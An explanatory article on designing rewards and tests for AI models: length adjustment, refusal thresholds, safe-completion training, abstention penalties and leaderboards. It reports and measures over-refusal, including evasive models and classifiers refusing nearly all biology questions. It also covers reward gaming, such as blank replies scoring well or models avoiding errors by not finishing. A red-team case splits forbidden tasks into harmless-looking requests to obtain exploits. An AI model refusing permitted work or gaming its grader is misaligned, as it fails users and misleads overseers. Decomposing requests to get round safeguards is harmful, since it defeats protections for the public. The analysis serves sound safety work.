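Long replies can raise test scores as well as training rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) notes that longer replies have more chances to meet HealthBench's positive criteria, and reports scores adjusted for length. OpenAI estimated the adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity settings.

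A reply of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. The deduction is only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses the criteria that physicians agreed on. Replies under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rates. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters on HealthBench, so its score rose from 52.1 to 55.0. On HealthBench Professional it averaged 2,894 characters, so its score fell from 56.6 to 54.0.

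The adjustment can greatly change the apparent gain from training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model whose HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its replies grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. At OpenAI's rate, the adjusted scores would be about 20.8 and 22.2, so the gain shrinks from 9.6 points to 1.4. This is a rough estimate, because the rate comes from different models and some of the extra text may have been useful.

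The same formula would need to change if it were used as a training reward. On HealthBench Hard, a blank reply would gain 4 × 3.92 = 15.7 points for being short, while GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score was only 20.2. A weak model could score higher by writing almost nothing than by trying to answer. Applying the deduction only above 2,000 characters would remove that incentive.

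## Grading refusals of risky requests

When a request could help someone do harm, the most damaging reply may be an accurate and complete one. A grader that scored only correctness would reward that reply, so the developer also has to decide how to score a refusal. The scoring arithmetic is nearly the same for a refusal as for "I don't know".

### The refusal threshold

Suppose helping a legitimate user earns B points, helping a harmful one loses C points, and refusing earns 0. If p is the chance that the help does harm, helping earns on average

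(1 − p)B − pC.

This is above zero when

p < B/(B + C).

It is the answering threshold in another form, with C/B as the penalty and 1 − p as the chance of being right.

| Benefit B | Cost C | Help when the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 0 | Any | Never help if there is any risk |

The last row describes a grader that punishes harmful help and gives nothing for legitimate help. Suppose 50 people ask how a household poison affects the body. One wants to hurt someone, the other 49 are students or worried parents, and the policy can't tell them apart. With B = 1 and C = 20, helping earns 0.98 − 0.40 = +0.58 on average, so the policy does best by helping. With B = 0, helping earns −0.40, so the policy does best by refusing all 50. Even if C is then lowered to 1, helping earns −0.02, which is still worse than refusing.

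Under GRPO, this grader gives the policy no incentive to help. Every reply to the 49 legitimate prompts earns 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. Refusals of the harmful prompt score above the group average, so training reinforces them.

Giving credit for legitimate help fixes this, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the sizes of B and C, as it does with λ. If the grader treats each prompt as either legitimate or harmful, and both groups have the same mix of replies, a harmful prompt pushes the policy towards refusing no harder than a legitimate one pushes it towards helping. A developer who sets C = 99 to get a 1% threshold would end up with a threshold of about 50%. Removing the division avoids this.

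### Evasive models and tests of needless refusal

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions. It attributes this to crowd workers' ratings, which had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, measures needless refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, much like the question about how to "kill" a Linux process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. A model that refuses everything does perfectly on the unsafe prompts and fails all the safe ones, so the two scores have to be read together. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the prompts may be getting too easy for the best models.

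*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that models may needlessly refuse, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a control. It tests 32 models. It also calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can often give a useful reply without the harmful part.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) turned written rules, including rules for wording refusals, into a reward. In a simplified example, the grader scores replies from 1 to 7 when a request calls for a firm refusal. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7. Each undesirable feature, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by one point, and a refusal that contains forbidden content gets 1. So "I'm sorry, I can't help with that, and you should be ashamed for asking" would get 6.

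The method uses such rankings to fit a safety reward based on simple statements about the reply, then combines it with a helpfulness reward model. This gives developers fine control over tone. But the rule in the example applies only after someone has decided that the request deserves a refusal, which is often the hard part.

### Grading the reply instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed that decision for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to judge whether a request was harmful, then either comply fully or refuse. This made o3 sensitive to wording. It fully answered a question about the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance, but refused a version that asked for the same information and sounded slightly more suspicious.

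In safe-completion training, the grader looks at how much harm the reply could do. A first stage of fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or clear violation, and in between for borderline ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked or offers useful alternatives. The reward is

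r = h × s.

OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not detailed guidance. The scores below are invented to show how the reward differs between replies to a question about these methods.

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one usable detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Broad overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
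| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A grader that rewarded only correct refusals would give the last two replies the same score. Here the bare refusal earns much less, so training encourages the model to offer something safe. The policy makes an exception for users who state a harmful aim, such as blowing up a building. The model should refuse them even if the information they want would otherwise be allowed.

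Multiplying the scores works poorly when harm could be catastrophic, because the lowest possible reward is 0. A reply that helps someone build a weapon therefore scores no worse than a useless one. Suppose a detailed reply has h = 1, and the safety grader either passes it with s = 1 or fails it with s = 0. If the best safe alternative scores 0.5, the detailed reply has the higher expected reward whenever the grader passes it more than half the time. A developer could raise that threshold to 99% by giving severe violations −49 instead of 0. Such a large penalty would also punish acceptable replies more heavily when the grader wrongly flags them.

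### How safe completion compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair came from a controlled experiment on a set-up similar to o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways, including general ability.

The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations and sampled four replies to each. A reasoning model labelled each prompt benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning that the request looks legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. It also judged whether each reply was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

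In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and barely changed safety on the other prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled experiment, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, but the rating scale accounts for much of the increase. A bare refusal scores 1, and a reply that offers only safety education scores 2. Adding a sentence of relevant safety advice to every refusal would therefore raise the average by about a point, even if users got nothing they had asked for.

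Human ratings provide better evidence. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which reply.

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
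| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved a lot and safety only a little, at least in the controlled pair. But the share of replies that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in that pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which suggests that safe completion mainly removed the worst failures.

Tests on 620 prompts about biological risks gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about 0.5 points. Among the replies that the grader marked unsafe, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment gave unsafe replies somewhat more often to malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

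The approach can maintain a firm line between allowed and forbidden requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Recent figures for both kinds of error

Developers now often report rates of harmful help and needless refusals together. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a 99.78% rate of safe replies to harmful requests and a 0.23% refusal rate on benign ones. Needless refusals rose from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

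The two error rates are almost equal, but needless refusals would far outnumber harmful answers in use. If one in 1,000 sensitive requests is harmful and the test rates hold, a million requests would produce about two harmful answers and 2,300 needless refusals. The total damage from each would be equal if one harmful answer did about 1,000 times as much damage as one needless refusal.

Recent Anthropic models working as agents have shifted in opposite directions on refusals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on cybersecurity tests in a coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.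 Both results look more like a change in the threshold for refusing than a better ability to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. The Opus 5.5 tests left out the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products.

Some models did better on one kind of error without clearly doing worse on the other. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless replies and one of the lowest needless-refusal rates of any recent model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add excessive caveats. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the results don't show error rates in ordinary use.

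Models still fail more often when people try to trick them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use attacks created to defeat earlier models, according to the system card.

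### Strictness outside the model

Developers also use separate classifiers to block risky requests, and these can be far stricter than the model itself. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledged that the new safeguards could hinder benign users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

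Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate was very high on some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators counted about 35% of tasks as refused.

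In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The new classifier lets through more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, so the improvement came at least partly from better separation of benign and risky requests, although the company did not report how many harmful requests the new version misses.

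### When to err on the strict side

The case for strictness depends on the size of C, the number of points deducted for each harmful answer. Suppose 0.5% of 1,000 requests are harmful and each legitimate answer earns 1 point. If each harmful answer loses 20 points, helping everyone gains 995 − 100 = 895 points. With the same chance of harm but a deduction of 100,000, as there might be for a question about growing a pathogen, helping everyone loses about 499,000 points.

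Anthropic makes this argument for having blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch. It judged that the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and that the harm could be catastrophic. A user's intent is also hard to infer from a biology query. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

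A fallback model reduces the benefit lost to strictness, because a blocked user still gets an answer. At B = 1 and C = 999, the refusal threshold is 0.1%. If a weaker model provides 80% of the benefit and none of the harm, the stronger model adds only 0.2 points of benefit, and the threshold for using it drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 999), or 0.02%.

This reasoning doesn't justify the same strictness on every topic. C should include only the harm that the model's help adds, so it is small when the information is in any library. Refusing a legitimate request also has a downside, and can make people less safe. A security team that can't get help finding flaws in its own software leaves them for attackers to find. For this reason, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but block them in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers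 the technique more useful to attackers.

Developers can also vary the threshold by user. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 without some of its restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With a threshold of 0.01%, a model should refuse a request from the general public that has a 0.1% chance of harm, but it should help if vetting lowers that chance to 0.001%. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

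Even a strict grader can miss harm if it judges each reply separately. When the security firm Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, its staff split forbidden tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Anthropic reviewed ten such sessions and found that four led to a working exploit, always with a weaker model supplying critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. Refusing every harmless-looking piece would also block much ordinary programming, so a grader for this kind of misuse needs the whole conversation, and where possible related ones, to score a reply.

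## Testing the trained model at several penalties

Accuracy alone can't show whether training with a penalty worked, because it treats a wrong answer and an "I don't know" alike. A developer needs three figures for the trained model: the shares of questions it gets right, gets wrong and abstains on. The score at any penalty λ is then

right − λ × wrong.

If the test prompt doesn't mention a penalty, one run of the test is enough to calculate this score for every λ.

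### How a small penalty reverses a ranking

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in their September 2025 summary for the company. The last five columns of the table below give each model's score per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −13.5 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
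| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | 9 | −4 | −56 | −212 |

The older model, o4-mini, is 2 percentage points more accurate but makes 49 more errors per 100 questions. The two scores are equal when 24 − 75λ = 22 − 26λ, which gives λ = 2/49, or about 0.04. At any higher penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

A model that abstains on every question scores 0 at any penalty. That beats o4-mini once λ exceeds 24/75 = 0.32, and GPT-5-thinking-mini once λ exceeds 22/26 = 0.85. So at a penalty of 1, the better of the two models scores slightly below one that never answers.

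Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because the possible losses grow with λ. High penalties also require large test sets. A model that gets 2% of 500 questions wrong makes only 10 errors, and at λ = 9 the margin of error from those mistakes is about 11 points per 100 questions. With 5,000 questions, it is about 3.5 points.

### Models trained at one penalty and tested at another

Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their five MATH models at all five training penalties. The table shows points per 100 problems, with the best score in each column in bold. These scores come from one attempt per problem, so they differ slightly from the earlier averages over 16 attempts.

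| Trained at | Tested at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **89.0** | 78.1 | 67.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 |
| λ = 1 | 88.3 | **81.8** | **75.3** | 55.8 | 23.3 |
| λ = 2 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 74.9 | **57.1** | 27.3 |
| λ = 5 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| λ = 10 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 51.6 | **39.2** |

Models tend to score best near the penalty they trained with. The exceptions are at λ = 2 and λ = 5, where the model trained at the next lower penalty scores 0.4 and 1.0 points higher, respectively. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

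The choice of training penalty matters much more at the extremes. At a test penalty of 10, the model trained without a penalty scores 59 points less than the one trained at 10. At a test penalty of 0, the model trained at 10 scores 25 points less than the one trained without a penalty. The models trained at 1, 2 and 5 score within 4.2 points of each other at every test penalty up to 5, so a developer with only a rough idea of the harm from errors could use any of them in that range.

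The logic-puzzle models followed a similar pattern. The model trained without a penalty scored 84 points per 100 puzzles when errors carried no penalty, but −236 at λ = 20. The model trained at λ = 10 scored 56 at λ = 20. The model trained at λ = 20 had stopped answering, so it would have scored about 0 at that penalty.

Testing at several penalties also allows a fairer assessment of methods that answer more questions but make more errors. Mohamadi and colleagues chained the five MATH models, starting with the most cautious and passing a question to the next model whenever one abstained. The full chain got 90.0% of problems right, more than any single model averaged, but got the other 10.0% wrong. At λ = 1 it scores 80.0, compared with 81.4 for the λ = 1 model alone. Leaving the λ = 0 model out of the chain raises its score to 81.7, only 0.3 points above the single model.

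### Telling frontier models the penalty

A different test states the penalty in the prompt and checks whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Mohamadi and colleagues ran this test on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, as well as prompts with no penalty.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. A model with 6% errors and no abstentions scores 94 − 6λ, so at λ = 25 even the most accurate model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Abstention rates were also close to zero on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In one reply, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest choice given the 5-point penalty, but then gave a wrong figure.

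GPQA's graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%. These rates are still far too low, because at a penalty of 100 answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident, and the models' accuracy on these questions without a penalty ranged from 24% to 74%.

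These results come from models that are now more than a year old, and tests of later models have had mixed results. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues found that newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly responded to the penalty. The four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published that May, responded, but too weakly. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini withheld more of the wrong answers it was unsure about when the prompt rewarded abstaining and encouraged honesty about uncertainty. None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

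The most detailed recent test used smaller open models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and to eight other models with up to 32 billion. The prompt stated a credit for abstaining that was equivalent to a penalty of 1, 3 or 9. In half the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often some of the models abstained.

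| Model | Without the line: λ = 1 | Without the line: λ = 9 | With the line: λ = 1 | With the line: λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect on abstention, but raising the penalty from 1 to 9 had almost none. Mohamadi and colleagues had concluded from their test that prompts can't override a trained habit of answering. Moon's results suggest a narrower conclusion, at least for small models: a prompt can easily make a model abstain, but it doesn't make the model abstain more often when the penalty is higher.

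A high abstention rate can be a sign of poor judgement. With the added line and a penalty of 1, the 12 versions answered only 7% of questions and scored about 5 points per 100. Moon then had each model answer every question and separately judge whether its answer was correct. After recalibrating these judgements on labelled answers, Moon kept only the answers with an estimated chance of being right above 50%. This raised the share of questions answered to 46% and the score to about 18.

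Moon also tested whether the models could apply the rule when told how likely an answer was to be right. Most barely responded to the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did respond, but on their own answers they abstained only about 3 points more often at a penalty of 9 than at a penalty of 1.

Training with a penalty changes behaviour far more than stating one. Before penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues' small medical model abstained on 6.6% of questions at a stated penalty of 1 and 5.9% at a stated penalty of 5. Separate models trained at those penalties abstained on 46% and 93% respectively.

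### AA-Omniscience

One public leaderboard already deducts points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer earns 0. The net score, which is the total per 100 questions, is therefore the score at λ = 1.

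The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained).

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. It can be high even if the model makes few errors overall. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If one gets 70 right and the other gets 20 right, their rates are 20/30 = 67% and 20/80 = 25%.

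Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, has a different leader on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46%, so it must have been wrong on 22% of questions, which leaves 10% for abstentions and partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate is about 22/32, or 69%. A similar calculation for Carbon uses its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%. The published figures are rounded, so the results below are approximate, especially at λ = 9.

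| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.8% | 11% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 17 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only when the penalty is below about 0.5. Artificial Analysis tested it with its default fallback, so a weaker model may have answered some questions.

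A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. Argon has a rate of 4% but is outside the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on an earlier version of the leaderboard was 1%, for a model with only a billion parameters. A model that never answers would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at the November 2025 launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that the penalty could be lowered to 0.5. That would let more models score above zero, but a model that never answers would still score 0.

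At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8. The current leader scored 54 on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

These figures don't show how the companies rewarded errors or abstentions in training. The leaderboard can't show whether a low error rate comes from a penalty, other training data or greater knowledge.

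Developers can run part of the test themselves, because Artificial Analysis has published a sample of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in v1.1 were almost perfectly correlated. Developers can then use the shares of right and wrong answers to rescore a model at whatever penalty suits their product.

### An acceptance test

The checks below are listed in a suggested order for deciding whether to release a trained model. The developer should set the pass marks in advance and use questions that were not used to train the model or to choose which version to keep. Running the starting model through the same checks shows what training changed.

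1. Measure coverage by difficulty. Group the questions by how often the starting model got them right in several attempts, and record the right, wrong and abstained shares for each group. Suppose λ is 3, half the questions are easy (95% right when answered) and half are hard (25% right). A model that answers 95% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones scores +13 per 100. A model that answers 60% of both has the same overall coverage but scores −36.

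This check is worth repeating with harmless changes to the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to abstain according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. If the model is supposed to follow stated penalties, it also helps to look for questions that it declines at a low penalty but answers at a higher one. Moon's 12 versions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions.

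2. Check calibration. Kalai and colleagues propose testing "behavioral calibration", which means that the model answers only when it is confident enough for the stated target, without having to report a number. For a model trained at one penalty, a simple check is whether the answers in each difficulty group are right more often than λ/(1 + λ). If accuracy on the hard group is below that level, the model is answering too many hard questions, even if its overall accuracy looks fine.

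If a product relies on stated confidence, developers should compare that confidence with accuracy on questions from the intended use. In Wang and colleagues' high-penalty tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 50 points. Recalibration may not transfer between subjects. When Moon recalibrated models on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the models scored worse than if they had never answered.

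3. Count hedges, and compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. This requires a written rule for where a hedge becomes an abstention. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading prompt, a reply says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the prompt counts the reply as not attempted. The choice of rule can change the results a lot. For one reasoning model, Moon's LLM grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

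4. Compare reply lengths with the starting model's, separately for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Count replies that hit the length limit without an answer as failures, and report their share, since a model can otherwise avoid errors by not finishing. If training included a length penalty, compare accuracy and stated confidence with a version trained without it, because the penalty may have changed both.

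5. Look for needless refusals. This means testing harmless requests that look risky as well as ordinary questions that the model should be able to answer. *Abstain-R1* reports abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Its trained model declined 68% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 9% for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also wrongly declined 20% of the answerable ones, compared with 19% for the Qwen model. The large gain on unanswerable questions therefore came with almost no increase in needless abstention. Without the second pair of figures, a developer couldn't tell this model from one that had simply become more cautious.

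6. Regrade the replies with a second grader that had no role in training, preferably from a different model family, and have people label a random sample. Moon's two LLM graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention in 97.5% of cases and, when both counted it as an answer, on whether it was correct in 98.2%. A program that matched answers against a list did worse, agreeing with human-checked labels on only 84% of a random sample, compared with 97% for the main LLM grader.

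At a high penalty, a few disagreements between graders can change which model scores higher. At λ = 9, changing one grade from right to wrong lowers the total score by 10 points, or 2 points per 100 questions on a 500-question test. In one of Moon's comparisons at that penalty, changing about three grades per model would have erased the difference between the two methods. If the second grader reverses a ranking, the developer should read the disputed replies before choosing a model.
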